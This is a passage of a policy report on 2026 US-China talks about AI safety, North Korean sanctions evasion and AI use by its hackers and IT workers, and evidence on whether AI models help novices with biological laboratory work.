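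The two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described China's one-page statement as light on detail. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. This is a fair point in the agreements' favour, because a channel with staff and procedures could still operate after Trump and Xi leave office.

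The leaders also discussed North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China omitted North Korea from its list of eight outcomes but included an understanding that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

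Bessent set out the most detailed agenda for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release matters for proliferation because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

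Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, adding that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump said only that they thought guardrails were good. On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises the contrast between the two men.

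China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

Bessent alone made the statement on military AI, a day later. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that a person should be "involved" whenever AI makes a military decision, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, whereas the second would cover only something on the scale of an invasion or a large missile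 strike. Later in the interview, he repeated only the second rule.

Bessent's version covers many more weapons than the 2024 statement but requires less human oversight. Biden and Xi wanted people to keep "control" of nuclear decisions, whereas Bessent's version would only have people "involved", which could mean watching a screen. It may also not cover an attack that starts a war, because such an attack may not look like a major military action when it begins.

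There is some reason to believe Bessent. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi would have had no difficulty agreeing. But Beijing did not mention the agreement in its own account, so it could easily reinterpret what Xi promised.

| Meeting | What American officials announced or described | What China published |
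|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol on best practices, to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents", and a shared use of the term "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; human involvement in major military action | Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

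It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On the 17th, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks to CNBC mentioned a session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

No text of the May protocol appears to be public either, and one may never have been written. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing what the talks should cover, and the September outcomes include a dialogue and a channel but no protocol. The protocol most likely became the dialogue. In the process, official descriptions stopped mentioning non-state actors, and by November the leaders were talking mainly about human control, which does not address proliferation.

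Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still disagree over AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), a report from the November meeting.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

In September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations for what the two governments might agree on. They drew on an unofficial dialogue in which both had taken part. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened it since 2019, bringing together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Neither government has publicly endorsed the recommendations.

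Both authors start from a similar fear, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the country under attack minutes to decide whether its rival ordered it. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else, but the victim would see the same thing on its screens in each case.

Sisson proposes that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. If both governments kept to this, an attack by a machine acting alone would be an accident, and each would have some reason to wait for an explanation. Jiang proposes explicit red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use a nuclear weapon or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and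 healthcare networks.

These rules limit who may give the order, but they would still allow a general to use AI to attack an enemy's nuclear command system, which might be as likely as an accident to start a nuclear war. Pakistan's proposal to the Conference on Disarmament would ban the use of AI for such attacks altogether. Sisson and Jiang's rules probably have a better chance of being accepted, since armed forces rarely give up a whole category of target.

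Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he argues, both countries could use identical language to justify very different levels of machine autonomy. One army might require an officer to approve every strike, while another might let an officer switch on a system in the morning and leave it to pick targets until evening, as long as somebody could switch it off. Both could endorse Bessent's sentence about human involvement. But each side may like the vagueness, because it lets them claim to be responsible without changing their plans, and a precise definition would invite questions about systems that both keep secret.

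His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might detect an intrusion and automatically strike back at the source. The other country's software or officers could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out how the exchange began. With a hotline, the first government could explain that its strike was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

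Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer a call. In an article published in January 2026, before the September agreement, she noted that they had refused American calls on an existing military line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. She attributes the refusal more to the structure of the Chinese system than to the mood that week. Low-ranking officers have no authority to speak to Americans on their own initiative, and nobody will talk until the top leaders decide how to respond, which could take days.

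If she is right, the hotline would fail in the case Jiang describes, where officers have only minutes. It could even do harm, because an American president who calls and gets no answer may take the silence for guilt. A possible remedy is one of the messages Jiang lists, "We are still investigating". It commits a government to nothing, and Beijing could authorise a duty officer to send it without asking anyone. The remedy depends on whether Xi's system would delegate even that much, which the two militaries could easily find out by holding regular drills.

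Freeman's objection is weaker for proliferation. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that thieves had copied an unreleased model, or an American company found a customer using its model to plan a chemical attack, an answer within two or three days could still be useful. The channel announced in September may therefore suit slow emergencies better than fast ones.

It also differs from what Jiang proposed. Treasury and trade officials negotiated it, and neither government has described it as a military line. China's description of the military memorandum does not mention AI. An incident that began in a military network could therefore fall outside both.

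Other Chinese scholars have suggested ways to build on the 2024 principle. Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so he wants agreed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. He would invite other nuclear powers to accept the principle, and names Britain, France and Russia. In Asia, India and Pakistan would matter at least as much, since their missiles could reach each other's territory within minutes. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian recommends narrow technical exchanges and joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies, because she thinks a sweeping framework is unachievable.

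### The conflict with open-weight models

Bessent's stated aim in May, to keep powerful models from non-state actors, conflicts with how most Chinese laboratories work. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open source because Chinese developers want to embed them widely in other people's technology at home and abroad. A laboratory cannot choose who downloads a published model, so a rule enforcing Bessent's aim would, taken literally, forbid publishing powerful models.

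American policy has the same conflict in a milder form. The United States does not restrict open-weight models, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value" and promised to encourage them. But the American companies that keep their best models on their own servers would lose little from a ban on open-weight models, while their Chinese competitors would have to change their business, so Beijing would probably conclude that the ban's purpose was commercial.

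The two governments could try to avoid the problem in several ways. The easiest would be to read the rule narrowly, as a promise to protect unreleased models from theft, which both already want to do. But this would do nothing about models that developers give away, and a group has no need to steal a model if it can download one nearly as good.

A second approach would set a limit on what developers may publish. For example, a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons could stay on its developer's servers while less capable models remained open. This comes closest to what Bessent described, but the two countries would have to agree on a test, a passing score and who grades it. They would also have to revise the limit as models improved. Neither country has suggested letting the other examine its unreleased models, and if nobody can check compliance, the limit would mostly restrain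 honest developers.

Or they could leave publication unrestricted and rely on each developer to test a model and reduce its dangerous abilities before releasing it. This fits Bessent's November agenda, but users can remove a published model's safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of open models as an unsolved problem and recommend that the two countries work on it together. Joint research would reveal few secrets, because the models are already public.

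Delaying publication might be a more practical compromise. A Chinese laboratory could offer a new model through its own servers for some months while defenders repaired the weaknesses it exposed, then publish the parameters. Anthropic similarly gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, though it had no plan to publish the parameters. A delay would give hospitals, banks and vaccine makers time to prepare, but it would not prevent proliferation. Each country would also have to include some of the other's institutions among the early users. However, Paul Triolo, an industry analyst cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

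Analysts disagree about whether to raise the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and any pressure over open models out of the dialogue. They want technical experts to exchange methods for finding and reducing a short list of dangers, including AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Neither side would bargain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action, meaning that each government does what it thinks sensible anyway and tells the other about it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements, which would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities too.

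The 2024 nuclear statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander offer as a model for what such talks might produce, is a poor match for open-weight release. A government that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons protects itself from its own software, so it gains even if its rival does nothing. A country that stops its laboratories from publishing model weights loses customers and influence, while much of the benefit goes to foreigners who might otherwise have been attacked. Governments do not usually accept such losses unless others do too. On this point McGuire seems to have the better argument, even if the negotiation he wants is much less likely to happen soon.

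The two countries' interests may be closer than their trade policies suggest. Xiao lists the growing ability of non-state actors to carry out cyber and biological attacks among the most pressing AI risks, and a Chinese city would be as exposed to an epidemic as an American one. China's government could also stop a model's release. Even the US government, which is hostile to regulation, intervened in June by using export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models, though it later relaxed the order. A serious incident involving a published Chinese model might change the Chinese government's position faster than any dialogue would.

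But American officials have made it harder for Beijing to limit open models voluntarily. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned in May that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats, and that China would not accept being brought under American-defined rules. A Chinese official who proposed limits on open models after Bessent's remark would seem to be accepting the American claim that Chinese models are dangerous.

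### What a deal would mean for the rest of the region

Other Asian countries would benefit from some agreements between the United States and China without signing them. If American and Chinese developers tested every frontier model before release to see whether it would help with WMD, a chemist in Bangkok would face the same safeguards as one in Boston. Fewer accidents between the two militaries would also benefit the countries between them, especially Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, which host American forces or let them use bases.

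The incident channel offers third countries much less. Suppose a Chinese laboratory learned that people in Southeast Asia were using one of its published models to plan an attack with a toxic chemical. Beijing might warn Washington, and Washington might pass the warning to Manila, its ally. Indonesia and Vietnam have no such alliance and would depend on Beijing or Washington choosing to warn them. Neither government, in describing the channel, has given other countries a role or promised to inform them.

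A limit on open-weight models would divide the region. South Korea and Japan have told the UN that they want to keep AI from contributing to WMD proliferation, and might welcome such a limit. India, Indonesia and Pakistan object to barriers that keep developing countries from technology. They raised these objections in 2025, before the summits, but the objections would apply with more force to a deal between the two countries that already have the best models. For a university that cannot afford an American subscription, or a government that does not want its data on foreign servers, a free Chinese model may be the only good one available.

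China has tried to present itself as the defender of those countries. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the new dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai argues more bluntly that AI governance cannot be a closed club of a few technological powers and must include the Global South.

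This position suits Beijing, which has more support in the UN General Assembly than among the home governments of the leading AI companies. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times reported. A promise to Washington to restrict open models would upset these partners, who had just signed up for Chinese technology. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and G7 members have discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules, so smaller states could soon have to choose between them.

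MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a wider network of technical agencies that share research but do not regulate. An earlier attempt, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in November 2024 without China. If Southeast Asia's AI safety network had secured a budget by then, it would be a natural member of a successor that included both the United States and China.

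In the meantime, Asian governments could make a smaller request of Washington and Beijing, to send a country a copy of any alert about misuse on its territory. This would not require either to limit its models or reveal how they work. Singapore could make the request at the regional meetings it chairs in 2027, which both American and Chinese officials attend.

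## North Korea: monitoring sanctions without the Security Council

Washington and Beijing can warn other countries about misuse of AI only if someone is monitoring it. North Korea is the region's most concrete case of a government using AI to help raise money for nuclear weapons and missiles. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, which they can move without a bank, and its IT workers take remote jobs under false names. A panel of UN experts tracked this income until 2024, when Russia ended its mandate. Eleven governments, not including China or Russia, then took over the work.

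### How the UN panel ended

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006. They ban its arms trade and freeze the assets of the bodies that run its weapons programmes. Since 2017 they have also required every UN member to stop North Koreans from earning income on its territory. A committee of Council members oversees the sanctions, and in 2009 the Council gave it a panel of eight experts. The panel analysed reports of violations, suggested ways to improve enforcement and identified people and companies for the committee to sanction, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

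The panel needed a new mandate each year. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, as Independent on Saturday's *Mandate to monitor North Korean sanctions lapses* (2024) reported. The experts' work ended on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the monitors had become a "weapon" of Western countries and spent their time on "trivial matters", according to VOA. Russia wanted the Council to renew the sanctions themselves every year, which Nebenzia thought might encourage Pyongyang to talk. China pushed for the same change, according to Radio Free Asia's *Russia's veto on North Korea sanctions watchdog sparks international criticism*. Under that rule, any permanent member could have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal,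 so the United States, Britain and France had a reason to refuse.

The American ambassador offered a different explanation, that the panel had recently reported violations inside Russia. Both motives may have played a part. North Korea was by then arming Russia for its war in Ukraine. It eventually sent at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and over 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*.

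### The team that replaced it

Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to monitor and report breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea. Six members are in the Asia-Pacific or North America (the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand) and five are in Europe (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands). The team's steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025).

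The team is a voluntary group with no mandate from the Council, though people easily mistake it for a UN body, as Greig (2026) did in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*. It cannot add a name to the UN sanctions list or require a government to answer its questions. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) therefore examines whether sanctions can succeed outside a UN framework, and identifies legitimacy as the team's main difficulty. But the duties the team reports on come from Council resolutions, which bind China and Russia no matter who reports a breach.

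The UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts. Their governments could slow its work, and RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* describes how the two had used threats over renewal to gradually reduce its autonomy. But the experts' participation made the panel's findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. The team, by contrast, can name Chinese banks without negotiating the wording with Beijing, but many of its footnotes cite only information from a participating state, which a sceptical reader cannot check.

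Companies supply some of the evidence that governments lack. For its second report, the team used material from the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, the freelance job site Upwork and Google's security business Mandiant, among others. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rated the report among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations.

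The Council's own committee still exists but is not very active. It apparently still had no chair for 2026 when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) came out. In November it amended one entry on its list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The eleven governments do not regard their team as a permanent substitute. In September they urged the Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), but Russia could use its veto again to block this.

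### How much money North Korea makes

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's arms trade with Russia. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) followed in October and covers cyber theft and IT work from January 2024 to September 2025. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, covers North Koreans who work abroad in any trade. Between the last two reports, the US State Department updated the figure for theft, as Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) noted.

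| Income | Period | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cryptocurrency | 2024 | $1.19 billion | 31 thefts, valued on the day |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | January–September 2025 | $1.65 billion | Nine thefts, valued on the day |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | All of 2025 | More than $2 billion | American update of January 2026 |
| IT work worldwide | 2024 | $350–800 million | Information from participating states |
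| All labour abroad | 2025 | $450–800 million | Participating states and open sources |

The first two rows come from governments working with Chainalysis and Mandiant. They counted only thefts they could attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. But Pyongyang received less than the hackers took, because brokers keep a share and cryptocurrency can lose value before anyone sells it.

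A few large thefts account for most of the money. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, nearly nine-tenths of the listed total for that year. The group behind the theft, which investigators call TraderTraitor, also stole about $1 billion of the 2024 total. TraderTraitor belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. IT workers who stole from cryptocurrency projects, sometimes as insiders, carried out nine of the 31 thefts in 2024 but took only about $23 million.

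The estimates for labour are much rougher. The third report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, mostly in China and Russia. Its range for their income cannot simply be added to the range for IT work, because both probably include IT workers abroad. Those who work online from North Korea belong only in the IT range.

It is also uncertain how much of this money pays for weapons. Most of the hackers and IT workers answer to bodies under UN sanctions, including the ministries of defence and atomic energy. MSMT found that these bodies spend at least part of their IT teams' earnings on their own activities, which include weapons production but also building projects and consumer goods. The sums still matter because theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. Together with arms sales to Russia, it probably raised the country's earnings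 above what they were before the Council tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

### What is known about its use of AI

The strongest evidence of AI use comes from accounts and files. OpenAI disclosed in February 2025 that North Korean users had asked its tools to help debug code, look up hacking software and research cryptocurrency. Some of these users had links to CryptoCore, another group in the same intelligence service. The MSMT reported that CryptoCore and TraderTraitor had obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that TraderTraitor also acquired accounts with the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025.

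North Korean IT workers use AI mainly to pass as someone else. They have used chatbots to invent applicants and image generators to create faces of people who don't exist. In spring 2024, Mandiant noticed two suspected North Koreans using AI writing tools while looking for work as developers and engineers. One of the jobs they sought required a US security clearance.

These observations show that North Koreans use AI, but not how much it helps them. The team believes that chatbots help them write malicious code and more convincing deceptive messages. Both claims are plausible, but the team's general discussion of AI takes up one paragraph of a report of about 140 pages and does not quantify the benefit. Measuring it would require comparing, for example, how many job offers an IT worker won per hundred applications before and after chatbots became available.

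There are good reasons not to attribute too much of North Korea's income from hacking and IT work to AI. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and over $600 million from the Vietnamese company behind the game Axie Infinity in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Income from IT work fell slightly in 2024, although AI tools were spreading quickly. The figures don't show a benefit from AI, though American investigations may have hidden one by reducing income.

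AI also does little to help thieves with the hardest part of cryptocurrency theft, turning stolen coins into usable cash. In March 2024 an insider, probably a North Korean IT worker, took $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. The thieves returned it the next day because they could not launder it efficiently. A chatbot could have improved the insider's English or code, but the operation still needed brokers and bank accounts to convert the money.

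Any evidence of a larger effect would probably come from events after September 2025, when the team's detailed account ends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, seven months later. A hacking group with a comparable model might need less skill and patience to break into an exchange. For IT workers, easy access to fluent English probably matters more. One was already running at least twelve false identities across Europe and the United States in late 2024, and AI makes it easier to keep up that many conversations at once.

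AI companies can see requests from users that no sanctions monitor could see. But OpenAI cannot see what the same users do on DeepSeek, and no developer can monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A company also rarely learns whether code its model helped fix was later used in a theft.

The workers could also help powerful models spread. Mandiant lists AI among the industries they targeted in 2024. An AI developer that unknowingly hired one could give a sanctioned state access to unreleased models as well as a salary. This risk is inferred from where the workers apply for jobs rather than from an observed theft.

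### Joint action by the United States, Japan and South Korea

The three allies have cooperated most closely on naming the thieves and warning employers. In December 2024, American investigators and Japan's National Police Agency jointly blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor for stealing $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The three governments issued a joint statement on cryptocurrency theft in January 2025. That August, they held an event with companies about North Korean IT workers.

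The sooner a group is named, the sooner exchanges can look for its transactions and block them. The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea within five days. Even so, according to MSMT, the thieves had converted all the proceeds into ordinary currency by September 2025. They used a broker in Hong Kong for more than $100 million and one in Russia for at least $60 million, including some of the Bybit money.

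Cooperation with employers may achieve more against North Korean IT workers. The team recommends that companies verify remote applicants' documents, check that names on bank accounts match, and avoid paying in cryptocurrency. These checks work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the application. The team does not mention AI in any of its eleven recommendations, and Google is the only major AI developer among the companies it thanks for contributing. The three governments could ask other major AI developers to report suspected North Korean accounts to the team, as Chainalysis and Mandiant already do with stolen funds.

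Sanctions by individual governments add some pressure. In late October 2026, the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

### How China, Russia and North Korea respond

In 2024, Russia's foreign ministry called the UN panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's enemies, according to NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an ‘obedient tool’ of North Korea’s foes*. That complaint is easier to make about a team made up of the United States and its partners. China was less openly hostile to the panel and abstained on its renewal, leaving Russia alone in opposition. Both governments have denied breaking the sanctions while blocking new ones, Taipei Times (2024) reported.

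China has been uncooperative with MSMT members. Since 2023 some members have given Beijing the names, passport details and bank account numbers of people in China who help to launder stolen cryptocurrency. China did not indicate that it had acted on any of this information. MSMT then published nearly all of it and reported that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money.

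North Korea rejects both the team and the sanctions. In October 2024, its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called the team "utterly unlawful and illegitimate" and cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which restricts UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. JURIST's *North Korea condemns formation of US-led sanctions monitoring team* (2024) gives her argument. Pyongyang's UN mission later objected that the team's members had "recklessly formed" it outside the UN system, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, since Article 2(7) limits what the UN may do and North Korea itself says the team is not part of the UN. Article 2(7) also exempts the Security Council's enforcement measures, which include sanctions.

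North Korea's replies in 2026 were mostly insults. In September it dismissed the team as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). In October a foreign ministry spokesperson made a more substantive claim, that the United States and its partners lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions". The team's own finding that North Korea probably earned more in 2024 than before the toughest sanctions gives that claim some support.

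### What the team can do without China and Russia

Publicity works best on governments that want to stay out of the reports. Greig describes how several responded after October 2025. Argentina opened an investigation into a suspected money launderer and froze some assets. Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger. Laos set up a national committee on the IT workers and told the team that 19 of the North Koreans the team had named were gone by 2025, though it denied that several of the listed companies existed. The team notified 35 countries before publishing its 2026 report so that they could respond or act first.

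Control over access to the dollar gives Washington a stronger tool. In late 2024 three of the team's members complained to Cambodia about Huione Pay, a payment company that North Korean hackers had used. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew the company's licence, but it kept operating. In October 2025 the US Treasury cut Huione Pay's parent group off from the American financial system. Cambodia, a small country with a large tourist industry, has reason to take the threat of such measures seriously. Russia has much less to lose because it is already under heavy sanctions.

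Enforcement in one place also moves IT workers to another. Those in Laos left the capital for a provincial town when officials began to watch them. When China tightened surveillance, one North Korean company rented a building just across the border in Sinuiju, where its staff could use the Chinese internet. MSMT estimates that IT workers inside North Korea can earn about as much as those abroad. Workers inside the country depend more on foreign helpers to find jobs and receive pay. Other governments can arrest those helpers, but the workers' internet connections run through Chinese and Russian companies.

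The team has least influence where a government takes part in the violations. MSMT reports that Russia created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean labourers, some of whom build military drones in Russian factories. Sanctioned coal exports have also recovered through shipping networks in China and Russia, according to a human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the UN panel may have contributed, but so may Russia's need for North Korean weapons, which more detailed reports would not remove.

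China is a more promising case because North Korea's IT workers have also caused it trouble. In April 2025 Chinese police reportedly detained one for stealing Chinese military secrets, and by July new IT workers were having difficulty entering the country. Beijing had for years ignored information about foreigners' losses, but it tightened control when its own secrets were at risk. The team's members might therefore have more success by privately giving Chinese police evidence of North Korean attacks on Chinese companies, including misuse of Chinese AI services. China could act on that evidence without recognising the team.

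## Biological and chemical weapons risks, and regional work against them

The region's governments have a stronger shared interest in keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons than in countering North Korea's hackers. An epidemic could reach any city in Asia, while the hackers harm some countries much more than others. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried and failed to spread disease in the early 1990s. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The largest experiment on uplift, the added ability AI would give a similar group today, took place in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

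### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the extra filters that developers use to stop dangerous requests.

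For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff taught safety but not technique, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide range of uncertainty, from a fall of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

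People with AI also got further through procedures they never finished. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference. They were held back because the models often recommended the wrong materials and the participants could not spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

The result is only weak evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By late 2026 the models were also more than a year old. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a small group would have to obtain without attracting attention, and nobody had to combine the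 tasks into a single project.

Many experts had assumed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments built on this assumption create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb, though making an explosive is a different problem from making a virus. The trial supports them in part, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that was thought to require a teacher. However, the very low completion rate for the whole sequence is evidence against their argument.

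### What developers and testers say about newer models

Developers' own assessments are more recent but harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, uses two thresholds. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers producing known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model has not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, because the model's recurring mistakes limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

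Anthropic is judging its own product, and outsiders can assess only the evidence it publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined that evidence for an earlier model and noted that the company depends on labour-intensive tests. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than one from May 2026.

Anthropic responds to the risk by restricting access. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In November it released a successor with strong safeguards to everyone, and biomedical organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, a version that lacks some of those safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An American company therefore decides whether a vaccine researcher in Jakarta or Hanoi counts as a legitimate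 scientist. India, Indonesia and Pakistan have objected to that kind of arrangement when governments proposed it.

Such vetting does not cover open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best of them trail the best closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the gap in biology is similar, then in early 2027 anyone could download a model as capable as Opus 5.5. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that an evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found it only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

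Chinese testers have also begun to publish comparisons. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, monitors models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek and OpenAI, for biological, chemical and other risks. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls the project the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the project's report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving. The poor result for GLM-5.2 is compatible with that finding, because models can improve from a low starting point.

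In November, the developers of Beam, another open model, instead compared it on biology questions with twelve other open models, at least eight of them Chinese, and rated its effect on biological risk as "Limited" (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). For some tests, a panel of three AI models graded the answers, and all three were from model families that Beam was competing against. Comparing a new model with existing ones mainly shows how much it adds to what people can already download. As published models become more capable, a more dangerous new model can pass the same test.

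Like chatbots, the specialised AI tools that researchers use to design proteins or predict how mutations change a virus are a concern. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that experts saw steady refinement in these tools but no fundamental shift, and that some of the newer ones still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly. Only 3 per cent of the 375 such tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international expert assessment.

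### Scientists who already have the skills

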